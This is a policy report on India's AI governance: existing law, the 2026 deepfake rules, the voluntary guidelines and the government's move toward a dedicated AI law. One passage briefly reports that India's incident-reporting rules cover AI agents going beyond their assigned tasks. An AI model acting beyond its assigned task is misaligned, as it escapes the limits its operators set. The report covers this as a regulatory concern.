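# Whether India will adopt binding AI safety rules, and how pressure from the United States and others bears on the choice

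## How AI is governed in India today

India has no Act of Parliament specifically on artificial intelligence (AI). General laws on computing, personal data, consumer protection and crime apply to it, and industry regulators oversee its use in their own fields. In November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI policy, added a set of voluntary guidelines. In December 2025 the government told Parliament that these measures were enough and that a law covering AI across all sectors was "not required at this stage", according to the official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). During 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, came to the view that India does need a law, and promised a consultation paper to start the process. The paper is now nearly a month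 late, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026).

It is an open question whether India will put binding duties on the companies that build AI and the people who use it. In this report, a binding duty is one in an Act, or in rules under an Act, that a court or regulator can enforce. Foreign governments have an interest in what India decides. The United States has the greatest interest because its companies build most of the leading models and it is negotiating a trade agreement with India.

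### Two meanings of "AI safety"

People in this debate use "AI safety" in two senses. The first is protecting people from harm that ordinary AI products already cause, such as deepfakes (fake images, audio or video that can pass as real), biased decisions about jobs, and the use of personal data without consent. The second is preventing severe misuse of the most advanced systems, such as in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and preventing humans from losing control of those systems.

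Indian officials tend not to separate AI safety from other concerns about AI. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) list six kinds of risk together, with deepfakes and biased hiring alongside "loss of control over AI systems". When Vaishnaw announced the consultation paper in October 2026, its topics were AI safety, deepfakes, user harm and a "human-first" approach, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). It is hard to tell from that list whether "AI safety" meant anything beyond the other items.

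Deepfakes and loss of control call for different laws. A rule against deepfakes can work through labels and takedowns, with most of the burden falling on the platforms where people post. To guard against loss of control, the drafting committee proposed human review at critical decision points, automatic circuit breakers, regular testing and audit trails, which whoever builds or runs the system would have to provide. India has had binding rules on deepfakes since February 2026, but it has none specifically on loss of control or on severe misuse of advanced models. A future "AI safety law" could turn out to be a tougher deepfake law, so the name alone would not mean that it covers the risks from advanced systems.

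### Acts of Parliament and the rules under them

Legal duties on AI companies can come from an Act of Parliament, rules the government makes under an Act, or directions from an industry regulator. Ministry advisories and voluntary guidelines have doubtful legal force or none.

An Act is the strongest of the five. Only Parliament can pass one. An Act can create crimes, fines and new regulators, and the courts enforce it. The most important Act for AI so far is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), India's basic law on computers and online services. Its offences include identity theft, cheating, violations of privacy and obscene publication, and they also cover deepfakes, as the law firm CMS explains in *AI laws and regulation in India*.

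The most important provision for the rest of this subject is the safe harbour for intermediaries in Section 79 of the IT Act. An intermediary is a service that carries other people's content. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* gives telecom and internet providers, online marketplaces, search engines and social media sites as examples. Parliament amended the Act in 2008 so that such a service is not liable for what its users put on it. If somebody uploads a defamatory video, the victim can take legal action against the uploader but not the site, as long as the site meets certain conditions. It must not initiate the transmission, choose who receives it or modify the content, and it must observe "due diligence".

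Parliament left it to the government to define due diligence through rules, which are binding without a new Act. MeitY writes the rules and publishes them in the official gazette (Indian lawyers say it "notifies" them). The current set, known as the IT Rules, dates from 2021. On 10 February 2026 MeitY amended them to deal with deepfakes, and the amendments took effect ten days later. CMS counts these as India's first binding obligations specific to AI. A service that lets people create or share realistic synthetic audio or video must now use technical measures to stop unlawful content, such as sexual images of people who did not consent, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people or events. It must label all other realistic synthetic content and embed permanent metadata showing where it came from. Large social media companies must also ask users whether a post is synthetic and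 check the answer.

A platform that breaks the IT Rules loses its safe harbour, so it can be held liable for its users' content. Somebody still has to sue or prosecute over that content under another law, which is why CMS describes MeitY as enforcing the deepfake duties "indirectly". The threat still works because a platform with hundreds of millions of users faces enormous legal exposure.

The threat of losing safe harbour works only on intermediaries. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2026 whether a chatbot is one, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to the news agency ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). MeitY's drafting committee had already written that the immunity would apparently not cover many systems that generate or modify content. Ordinary law still applies to a company outside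 the definition, but the government can't use its main means of pressure on online services, because the company has no safe harbour to lose.

The IT Act also gives the government two ways to get material taken down. It can issue blocking orders under Section 69A, on grounds the Act specifies, and notices about unlawful content under Section 79 (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026). Both powers apply to material already online and do not cover how a company trains or tests a model before release.

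The other main Act is the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023. An organisation that processes personal data must have a lawful purpose and, usually, the person's free and informed consent. It must also keep the data secure and give notice of breaches. "Significant" data handlers must also carry out impact assessments and audit their algorithms. A developer who trains an AI model on people's personal data without consent may be breaking the Act, although the committee noted that the exemption for publicly available data leaves this open to dispute.

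Much of this Act is not yet in force. The government notified the detailed rules only in November 2025 and is phasing them in until May 2027, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. In early 2026 it had yet to appoint the chair and members of the Data Protection Board, which is to enforce the Act.

### Regulators, advisories and guidelines

Several industries have their own regulators. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, names the Reserve Bank of India for banking, the Securities and Exchange Board for the stock market and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority. Each can issue directions on technology, cybersecurity and risk to the firms it supervises, and penalise those that disobey. For a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, a Reserve Bank direction is about as binding as any rule MeitY could issue.

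These regulators have so far taken a light approach to AI itself. CMS lists two pieces of guidance, a Reserve Bank framework with 26 recommendations for responsible AI in finance and a Competition Commission of India report recommending that companies audit their own AI systems. Even stricter sector regulators would leave a gap, because a general-purpose model sold to banks, hospitals and schoolchildren belongs to no one sector, and India has no single authority for AI.

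Sources disagree about whether advisories are binding. An advisory is a letter in which a ministry tells companies what it expects of them, and MeitY sends them often. The latest, in December 2026, called on platforms to pass government takedown notices on to the users affected, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). Earlier ones told platforms to keep their AI systems free of bias and to label unreliable output. CMS describes these as mandates. But ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) points out that no rule tied advisories to safe harbour, so a platform could contest or ignore one without consequence. Mondaq's legal commentary *From Safe Harbour to Command-and-Control* largely agrees, saying that the advisories were legally ambiguous and that companies that followed them did so to manage risk. The view that advisories were not binding looks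 right, since neither a court nor a regulator can enforce a duty that no law contains. Companies may still have complied, because a platform that needs the ministry's goodwill has reason to follow its advisories even without a legal duty.

In March 2026 MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules that would oblige intermediaries to follow its advisories, directions, codes of practice and even guidelines, or lose safe harbour. In August an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might notify this provision separately (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026). If it takes effect, MeitY will be able to create an enforceable duty for platforms by issuing one of these documents.

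Voluntary guidelines, of which the *India AI Governance Guidelines* are the main example, have the least legal force. Anybody can write them, and a company faces no legal consequences for disregarding them. The *Guidelines* give a "lack of legal enforceability or punitive action" as a defining feature of voluntary measures. The drafting committee hoped that reputation, peer pressure and incentives would encourage compliance instead, and expected some measures to become mandatory as the industry matures. This has already happened once, with labels and unique identifiers for AI-generated content, which MeitY first requested in advisories and the IT Rules have required since February 2026.

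### Who decides

MeitY would draft any AI law. It already writes and enforces the IT Rules, and the drafting committee gave it the task of both promoting AI adoption and regulating AI, which sometimes conflict. Since April 2026, a committee of ministries called the AI Governance and Economic Group has coordinated policy across government.

Government funding for AI goes mainly to promotion, chiefly through the IndiaAI Mission. The Mission has a budget of ₹10,371.92 crore (about 104 billion rupees) over five years for subsidised computing power, shared datasets and Indian-built models, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026). It also set up the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a network of universities, companies and government bodies that researches AI risks and develops testing methods. The institute has an advisory role, and regulators remain responsible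 for enforcement.

Parliament has to pass any new Act, but in practice it waits for the government to introduce a bill. Individual members can also introduce bills. Three on children's online safety were on the agenda in the July–August 2026 session, but Nadkarni, writing in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for privacy professionals, expected none of them to advance. Parliament's standing committee on communications and information technology, which can recommend laws to the government but cannot make them, has held hearings on the effects of AI.

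The courts apply existing law to AI case by case, and they can strike down rules that exceed the Act they were made under. Challenges to the IT Rules of 2021 were still pending in the Delhi High Court at the start of 2026. Judges can also act faster than legislators. Nadkarni recounts that on 5 August 2026 the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to remove deepfakes of a cabinet minister and asked why victims should have to go to court to get this done.

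### Main dates

- **2018:** NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, publishes a national AI strategy.
- **25 February 2021:** MeitY notifies the IT Rules.
- **August 2023:** Parliament passes the Digital Personal Data Protection Act.
- **March 2024:** The government approves the IndiaAI Mission.
- **5 November 2025:** MeitY publishes the *India AI Governance Guidelines*.
- **19 December 2025:** Prasada tells the upper house of Parliament that India does not need a general AI law at this stage.
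- **20 February 2026:** The deepfake amendments to the IT Rules take effect.
- **9 July 2026:** MeitY's top civil servant, S. Krishnan, announces that the ministry will begin drafting AI regulation, as Nadkarni reports.
- **8 October 2026:** Vaishnaw promises a consultation paper within a month, in Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).
- **23 October 2026:** Vaishnaw tells a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).
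- **6 December 2026:** The paper has still not appeared, and MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models, Hindustan Times reports.

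## The case for relying on existing law and voluntary guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* make the fullest argument against a new AI law. They argue that existing laws can already deal with many of the harms AI causes, that voluntary measures can cover newer risks while the industry is young, and that Parliament can legislate later if these prove inadequate. The government took the same position in a statement to the upper house of Parliament on 19 December 2025. Supporters of a law still have to answer this argument, even though its most senior defenders in the ministry have since moved towards a law.

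### What the committee recommended

MeitY's instructions to the committee pointed towards light regulation. It asked for a framework that promotes innovation and adoption while reducing risk, and for practical guidance that would make business easier and help Indian firms compete globally. Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the engineering university IIT Madras, chaired the committee. Other members came from MeitY, the telecoms department, NITI Aayog, the law firm Trilegal and iSPIRT, a think tank for the software industry. The membership list includes nobody from a consumer or civil rights group, although the committee reviewed more than 2,500 public submissions on an earlier draft.

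The committee adapted seven principles, or "sutras", from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. Trust comes first, because people will not adopt technology they distrust. AI should put people first and leave them in final control as far as possible. It should be fair to marginalised groups, and someone identifiable should be accountable for it. Users and regulators should be able to understand what it does, and it should be safe, robust and economical with resources. Under the remaining principle, Innovation over Restraint, "responsible innovation should be prioritised over cautionary restraint", other things being equal. This principle matters most in deciding whether to legislate, because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction.

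The recommendations cover six areas: infrastructure, capacity building, policy and regulation, risk mitigation, accountability, and institutions. On infrastructure and capacity building, the committee wanted the government to speed up the adoption of AI with subsidised chips, loans and tax rebates for small businesses, and training for officials and police. On regulation, it wanted sector regulators to govern the applications of AI but not the underlying technology. For example, the Reserve Bank would look at whether a lending system treats applicants fairly, but no one would regulate the general-purpose model the system is built on.

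The case for relying on existing law leaves room to amend it. The committee saw an "urgent need" to review statutes for gaps and wanted targeted amendments to fill them. One of its examples is the Act that bans doctors from telling parents the sex of a foetus, which India passed to prevent sex-selective abortion. An AI model that reads scans could reveal the sex without a doctor. The committee also wanted Parliament to amend the IT Act to clarify how the Act classifies AI systems and who is liable for them.

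The committee proposed duties in proportion to the likely harm. A low-risk product might need only a transparency report and a way for users to complain, while one used in health or finance might need further safeguards. But the committee left the risk classification for later, to be based on evidence of harm in India, so a company cannot tell from the *Guidelines* whether its product is high-risk.

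That omission makes it hard to interpret Prasada's December statement to Parliament, reported by the Press Information Bureau, that the framework does "not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". Since the framework is voluntary, any restriction has to come from the laws behind it. He also said the framework created no independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies, and that enforcement would stay with sector regulators.

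Companies can voluntarily adopt principles, such as the responsible AI playbook from Nasscom, the software industry's main association. They can also follow technical standards, sign joint commitments such as the G7 code of conduct for advanced AI, or submit to audits. In return, the committee suggested steering venture capital towards responsible firms and giving them government certificates, technical help, and access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some protection from legal liability. The committee also wanted the government to mandate complaint channels and require human oversight of AI in critical infrastructure, though it did not name a law under which to do so.

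### What would justify a law later

The committee concluded that, "given the current assessment of risks", India needs no separate AI law "at this stage". If existing rules could not handle new risks to individuals, the government could create additional rights or obligations. Experience with voluntary measures could provide the evidence for binding ones. The long-term part of the action plan includes new laws "to account for emerging risks and capabilities".

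The committee did not specify a number of incidents, a level of capability or a date that would trigger a law. The closest it came to a deadline was suggesting that MeitY might publish a schedule for compliance with the accountability measures "in the next 9-12 months", a period that ended in November 2026. This vagueness makes the position hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply that there is not enough evidence yet. It also left the government free to change its mind in 2026 without contradicting its own framework.

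### The bodies meant to carry it out

Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* reproduces the lists of members and tasks for the group that coordinates AI policy. Vaishnaw chairs the group and Prasada is vice-chair. The other eight members are the principal scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, the head of NITI Aayog, the top civil servants of four departments and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat.

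The AIGEG differs from the group the committee proposed. The committee wanted the principal scientific adviser to chair it and suggested seats for regulators, including the Reserve Bank, the Competition Commission and the Data Protection Board. No regulators sit on the actual group. They "retain their domain-specific roles", according to IndiaAI's *Government of India constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group*, so the AIGEG has to coordinate enforcement bodies that are not among its members. Its tasks include studying gaps in the law, assessing the effect of AI on jobs, and sorting uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". It can issue guidelines to hold firms to local law, but its terms of reference give it no power to inspect, fine or give orders.

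An expert committee advises the AIGEG. MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), a two-page memorandum of 13 April, lists six members: MeitY's top civil servant, who chairs it; Ravindran; the director of IIT Gandhinagar; and one representative each from Nasscom, the Data Security Council of India and the hardware makers' association MAIT. Industry has half the seats. The drafting committee had also wanted experts in law, public policy and national security. The expert committee's role is purely advisory, and the memorandum gives it no staff, budget or deadlines. It had announced neither a first meeting nor its priorities when it was set up, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework*.

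The IndiaAI Safety Institute is the oldest of the three bodies, but its status is the least clear, and by October 2026 it was not yet what the plan called for. The government announced it in January 2025, and its member institutions were to take on projects under the IndiaAI Mission's "Safe and Trusted" programme, according to IndiaAI's official account, *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The drafting committee also wanted it to write draft standards and to have a dedicated secretariat and "adequate resources", for which it gave no figure. In November 2025 the *Guidelines* described the institute as already established. Yet in October 2026 the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said its "formal constitution" was still to come, in Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026). The same month, the Hindustan Times ran an opinion piece titled *India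 must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026).

Shrivastava counted 13 projects under the Safe and Trusted programme. They include work on detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and testing the security of generative AI, according to Tech Observer's *IndiaAI selects five AI projects for deepfake detection*. These projects are useful against everyday harms, but India has produced little work on the safety of the most advanced models. Mayank Vatsa, an AI researcher at IIT Jodhpur, complained at the same October event that India had not produced "a single AI safety benchmark", meaning a standard test for comparing how safe models are.

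The AIGEG, the expert committee and the Safety Institute cannot compel companies to act. That power remains with MeitY under the IT Rules, the sector regulators, and CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency. CERT-In's 2022 directions require organisations to report cybersecurity incidents within six hours and keep their logs for 180 days. In September 2026, ministry officials said that the reporting duty already covers cases where AI agents go beyond their assigned tasks, and that they were tightening the deadlines and content of the reports, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). Raj (2026), in *CERT-In AI War Room*, reported in July that CERT-In had also opened an "AI war room" to look for weaknesses in advanced foreign models. The reporting duty is probably the best example of existing law covering the risks of advanced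 AI, but it applies only after something has gone wrong and doesn't require developers to test a model before release.

### The argument

Most laws apply to what people do, whatever tools they use. Impersonating someone with a deepfake is an offence under the IT Act and the criminal code. A company that exaggerates the reliability of its AI product breaks the Consumer Protection Act. Using a biased hiring tool can breach the laws that protect disabled people, transgender people and disadvantaged castes. In December 2025 Vaishnaw told Parliament that the data protection Act covers all AI apps and models (Lokmat Times' *AI apps, AI models covered under latest personal data protection law* (2025)).

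On this view, a new statute would mostly duplicate existing ones. S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that month that India already had many laws and that the ministry should avoid a new one "unless you absolutely have to", according to Rediff's *AI Regulation*. The best evidence for this approach came two months later, when MeitY issued its deepfake rules only about three months after the *Guidelines* called for action. A new Act would almost certainly have taken longer.

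Technology also changes faster than Parliament can legislate. The IT Act's definition of an intermediary, for example, covers cyber cafes but leaves the status of chatbots unclear, and the committee expected autonomous AI agents to force another rethink. MeitY has since run into the same problem with its delayed consultation paper. This is a good reason to keep technical details out of an Act, but a much weaker reason to have no Act. Parliament can state a general duty and leave the details to rules that the ministry can change quickly, as it has done with safe harbour.

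Binding rules could also burden small firms. Compliance has fixed costs, such as lawyers, documentation and audits, which take a larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. The committee therefore told regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they were necessary. *AI governance guidelines*, a commentary by the consultancy EY, goes further and warns that even voluntary codes must not become "onerous for nascent enterprises". India has a direct stake in this because in 2025 the IndiaAI Mission was paying part of the computing costs of four start-ups building Indian models.

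But India could protect small firms without exempting large ones. The IT Rules already put extra duties on large social media companies, and an AI law could do the same for the largest developers. The committee did not estimate the cost of compliance, so it is hard to say how much protection start-ups would need.

The last step in the argument is that India should collect evidence of harm before it writes rules. Harms differ between countries, and a list of high-risk uses copied from Europe could easily miss sex selection or caste discrimination. The committee proposed a national database of AI incidents where organisations could report their own failures without fear of penalties. The Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras has drawn up a design that includes an authority to run the database, a reporting form and a classification of risks.

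This is sensible for everyday harms, but if reporting is voluntary, companies will probably under-report, and the lack of reports can then look like a lack of harm. The committee also scheduled the working database for the medium term, so the evidence would arrive well after the government had to start making decisions.

The approach fails for severe risks, because waiting for domestic evidence that an advanced model can disable a power grid means waiting until one has done so. Asked in September 2026 whether India should slow its AI work, ministry officials told the Press Trust of India, in a report carried by Business Standard, "We are not at the frontier end of it". This is a fair reason for Indian laboratories not to pause, but it doesn't address the danger to India from models built elsewhere, which Indian companies use and foreign attackers can use to attack those companies.

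### Who holds this view

Government support for this view was strongest in late 2025. When the framework was launched in November, Krishnan described a strategy of consulting widely and strengthening existing laws, according to Mondaq's *MeitY releases India AI Governance Guidelines with deliberate focus on enabling innovation*. In February 2026, India hosted an international AI summit in New Delhi that encouraged companies to make voluntary commitments on transparency and safety research, according to the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026).

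Support within the government for the voluntary approach then weakened quickly. The AIGEG was supposed to carry out that approach, but in late April, about two weeks after it was formed, senior officials expected it to push for a unified legal framework for AI companies, including the developers of large language models. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) quotes one of them as saying that "AI presents a different set of challenges" from other internet businesses.

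Outside government, the clearest support for this position comes from people who helped to write it. Amlan Mohanty, a member of the drafting committee, published a paper through CeRAI in April 2025 on how to make self-regulation of AI work, and the committee drew on it. Nasscom has endorsed voluntary principles in its playbook. Nasscom and the other two industry bodies have a channel to the ministry through their seats on the expert committee, but those seats are not evidence of what they advise.

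### The main objection and the reply

Voluntary duties tend to fail when a company gains by ignoring them, which is when they matter most. Suppose two companies are building chatbots that give medical advice. One spends three months checking for dangerous answers in Hindi and Tamil, while the other launches at once and takes the customers. The careful company has paid for safety that mostly benefits other people, so it has a reason to be less careful next time. Even a company that would happily test its product may not be able to afford to if its competitors don't. A binding rule would remove this problem by imposing the same cost on both companies.

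The committee knew this and wrote that what matters is that "firms feel meaningful pressure to comply." It proposed several sources of pressure short of law. Companies would publish the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). Auditors would help validate companies' claims, and competitors and civil society would report violations. Parliamentary committees would question companies about their promises. Some safeguards would be built into the technology so that nobody could skip them.

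Most of these measures depend on information that the company controls. A competitor can see that a chatbot carries no warning label, but not that its developer skipped a test before release. If publishing test results is optional, the companies with the worst results have the most reason not to publish. Built-in safeguards are more promising where the government runs the system, as with India's digital identity scheme, but they are harder to impose on a model that a company trains in California. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), which went to Parliament in March from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, proposes rewards, but a certificate or a place in a sandbox is worth a lot to a start-up in Bengaluru and very little to OpenAI. The committee can also only recommend action.

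The better reply is that a company that ignores voluntary measures is still subject to criminal law, consumer law and its sector regulator, and may have to pay compensation if its product hurts somebody. The committee said this depends on "predictable and timely enforcement". It also expected binding enforcement to follow where voluntary compliance fell short, as happened with deepfake labels.

This reply works reasonably well for the medical chatbot. A patient who gets dangerous advice knows which product it came from and can complain or sue, which gives the developer a reason to test. The reply works badly when attackers use an advanced model in a cyberattack, because the victims may never find out which model it was, and the damage could be more than any developer could pay.

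## The case for a dedicated AI law, and the ministry's change of mind in 2026

In December 2025 Krishnan wanted to avoid a new law unless India absolutely needed one. On 3 July 2026 he said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation", according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). Vaishnaw had said much the same in June, and in October he promised a consultation paper. They argue that AI now poses threats the IT Act was not written to address, and that other governments have started to regulate it. In March, members of Parliament had already asked the government to consider a law, mainly to protect people from fraud and deepfakes.

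The government has changed direction on AI regulation before. Carnegie India (2024), a think tank in New Delhi, recounts that in April 2023 the government told Parliament it was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of AI". Around the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act, a planned replacement for the IT Act, that referred to regulating "high-risk AI systems". In March 2024 the ministry issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism.

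The ministry has moved in both directions on regulation within three years and could move again, so its 2026 statements are weaker evidence of a coming law than they would be from a government with a settled view. The 2024 episode is also a reason to take consultation seriously, because MeitY tried to require permission for AI models by letter. Such a requirement is about the strictest measure a government can impose on a model short of a ban.

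### What members of Parliament asked for

The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology presented its report to both houses of Parliament on 30 March 2026, after hearings that began in January 2025. Its members come from several parties, and Nishikant Dubey of the ruling party chairs it. In the report's closing paragraphs, the committee urged the government to "explore the possibility of a comprehensive legislation" against the misuse of AI and to consider age limits on certain platforms. It argued that several countries already have binding laws and that people, "especially women and children", need protection from financial fraud, intimidation and deepfakes.

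This is a cautious recommendation. The committee suggested exploring a law, which commits nobody to passing one, and did not say what the law should require or who should enforce it. Most of the report's more than 250 pages are about how ministries use AI and how India could use more of it.

The committee also recorded the Home Ministry's statement that a Digital India Act was being drafted to replace the IT Act and deal with "emerging issues of AI". It hoped that Parliament would soon pass the Act. The ministry's statement is hard to reconcile with what Prasada had told the upper house in December, unless the government does not count the Digital India Act as an AI law. It is unclear whether the law that Vaishnaw and Krishnan began to discuss in June is a new project or the Digital India Act under another name.

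Some of the committee's evidence was out of date. The committee urged MeitY to speed up its draft rules on deepfakes, but the final rules had already been in force for five weeks when it adopted its report. The recommendation is therefore better evidence of the political mood than of a gap in the February rules.

The Home Ministry, which oversees internal security, gave the Standing Committee the most specific case for stricter rules. Its officials described criminals using AI to clone voices, build fake banking apps, write malware that adapts to avoid detection, and generate sexual images of children. In June 2025 they told the committee that India needed to "develop and enforce" national standards for AI and to require social media companies to use AI to catch deepfakes and scams. The Home Ministry thus asked for binding duties a year before MeitY's leaders publicly supported a new law.

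Civil society had little part in these hearings. The outside witnesses at the first hearing came from Nasscom and Amazon Web Services, and the later hearings were with ministries and public agencies. The committee that drafted the voluntary guidelines also had no member from a consumer or civil rights group, so the case for victims in these forums has come mostly from MPs and police officials.

Nadkarni describes the three bills from individual MPs that were on the agenda in July and August 2026, all of them about children online. Baijayant Panda's would require a parent's authorisation for a child under 13 to open a social media or gaming account. Kartikeya Sharma, who also sits on the standing committee, proposed protective default settings for younger users and limits on their access to social media at night. Manish Tewari's would make platforms anticipate risks to children and reduce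 them through the design of their services.

None of the three is an AI law, and a private member's bill almost never passes in India (Parliament last passed one in 1970). But Tewari's bill has the structure a law on AI developers would probably need. The IT Rules mostly set out what a platform must do about particular kinds of content. A duty to anticipate risk would instead require a company to look for problems before anyone is hurt, and it could apply to a chatbot as easily as to a social network.

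### What Vaishnaw and Krishnan said, June to October

Vaishnaw made his first clear statement on 9 June, in an interview with the Press Trust of India. Asked whether India would pass a dedicated AI law or keep amending the IT Act's framework, he called the subject very complex but said "there is a requirement for a new law", because the world of AI is so different from that of 2000, when Parliament passed the Act. He added that the government was talking to industry and wanted innovation to continue "while our citizens remain safe", according to Rediff's *India May Need New Legal Framework For AI, Says Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw* (2026).

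The IT Act's age is a weak argument by itself for a new law. MeitY told the standing committee that the Act is technology-neutral and covers AI like any other computer system, and Prasada repeated this in Parliament a few weeks after the interview. Vaishnaw's argument is stronger if it rests on whom the Act places duties on. These are mainly intermediaries, and Prasada's July answer to a question from Tewari left unclear which chatbots count as intermediaries. A new Act could place duties directly on AI developers.

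Krishnan made a more modest argument at a cybersecurity event in Delhi on 3 July. He said existing law had been adequate for India's "initial concerns", such as deepfakes and labour issues, because the ministry could make new rules under it. For the threats now emerging, he said, "We may need to make a new law" (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). This fits the *Guidelines*, which always allowed for legislation later.

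At the same event Krishnan described a case that did not involve AI but shows how the ministry usually acts after harm has occurred. People had used three Chinese apps to switch off battery-powered vehicles remotely. After videos of disabled e-rickshaws went viral, the ministry asked Google and Apple to remove the apps from their stores.

On 9 July Krishnan said the ministry would begin discussions with different groups and start drafting. He also said ministries had made about 762 suggestions for where the government could use AI, so the same officials were preparing both to regulate the technology and to expand its use. Nadkarni took the announcement to mean that the government was testing whether laws written without AI in mind are enough to govern it. The form and scope of the new rules, and their relation to existing law, were still undecided.

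Ten days later Krishnan gave a new reason, telling the business channel NDTV Profit that "the loudest voice against AI regulation was from the US" but that the Americans were now regulating access to certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). He wanted a "well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that AI platforms "must follow". He said India had exchanged notes on regulation with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI and chips. He also warned that designing a law to keep pace with the technology "will take some time" (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026).

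Vaishnaw set a much faster timetable on 8 October, at the Indian launch of a World Bank report on AI. The consultation paper would come out within 30 days and "form the basis for the regulations on AI", according to Business Standard's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days* (2026). IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes him as saying "I will request the department to come out with" it, which suggests that the paper was at an early stage. The wording is odd because Krishnan had said in July that the work was about to begin, and it makes the missed deadline less surprising.

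It was also unclear how binding the result would be. Vaishnaw said that a law alone could not regulate AI and called for a "techno-legal" approach, the government's phrase for combining legal duties with technical measures such as labels, detection tools and testing. "A bulk of these regulations will have to be undertaken by the industry", he said. He could have meant that the law would put most of its duties on companies, or that companies would regulate themselves. Self-regulation would leave India close to where it was under the *Guidelines*.

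In the same speech he announced a measure that could affect companies sooner than an Act would. The government would draw up a list of approved start-ups and companies, and only those on it could bid for AI projects from central and state departments. The conditions for getting on the list could work much like binding rules, but only for firms that want government business.

Vaishnaw was clearest on 23 October, when he told a conference held by the broadcaster NDTV that the risks of AI had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He noted how quickly banks, manufacturers and insurers were adopting AI, and wanted human oversight across AI systems and their uses. He also urged the countries with the strongest AI industries to agree on shared principles for evaluating the technology. He set out no draft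 duties for any industry, and the consultation paper was now due in the "coming weeks", with no date. EconoTimes pointed out that he did not say what had prompted the change since December.

### How good the reasons are

On 8 October, Vaishnaw described deepfakes at greater length than any other danger. He called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" and said they were improving so fast that people struggled to tell them from genuine recordings, The New Indian Express reported. He is right, but deepfakes justify a new Act less than his other reasons do, because they are the one area where India already has binding AI rules. Since February, platforms have had to remove AI-generated content within three hours when a court or competent authority flags it. MeitY has also proposed that labels stay visible throughout a video, which it could require through another amendment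 to the IT Rules.

A deepfake law could still help by defining the wrong and giving victims a quicker remedy. Courts now deal with deepfakes through general protections for reputation, dignity and personality, as Nadkarni notes, so a victim may have to hire a lawyer and argue from principles that predate the technology. India could pass such a law without adopting a general law on AI.

The argument from cyberattacks is better. Nadkarni cites an annual IBM study that classified 26% of malicious data breaches in India as AI-generated and put the average cost of a breach at a record 255 million rupees, up 15.9% in a year. These figures call for some caution, because IBM sells security services and an "AI-generated" breach could begin with just a well-written fraudulent email. The study also found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their own security lost an average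 of 213 million rupees per breach, against 316 million for those without. Better-run companies probably buy more of these tools, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, the gap suggests that helping Indian companies defend themselves could reduce the damage whether or not Parliament passes a law.

A law could add to CERT-In's reporting rules by requiring developers to test their models before release. Krishnan did not make this argument in the 3 July remarks that newspapers carried. He said only that new threats may need new rules.

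Krishnan's point about regulation abroad is mostly political. Other countries' rules are little guide to whether India's own laws are adequate, but they affect how hard it is politically to pass a new one. In 2025 an Indian AI law would have conflicted with the American government's stated dislike of regulation, and Indian officials could reasonably have worried about looking hostile to investors. Once Washington controls who may use some frontier models, it is harder to argue that only Europeans regulate AI. However, the American measures restrict access to models and do not necessarily protect their users, so they are a poor template for the law Vaishnaw described.

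Vaishnaw and Krishnan did not cite any of the 2026 security incidents involving AI agents when they announced the change, though the incidents may well have influenced them in private. In September, when ministry officials discussed agents going beyond their tasks, they said that CERT-In's existing reporting rules covered such cases, which was an argument for relying on existing law.

The senior officials who spoke anonymously to Aryan in April expected a framework for every company that offers AI tools in India, including foreign ones, with clear limits on what the products may do. "Companies developing and offering AI tools must be held accountable", one said. If the officials were well informed, the ministry was moving towards a law at least six weeks before Vaishnaw said so and cannot have been reacting only to events in June. The timing would fit a response to Parliament's March report,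 but neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan gave that report as a reason.

### Protecting users or restraining frontier models

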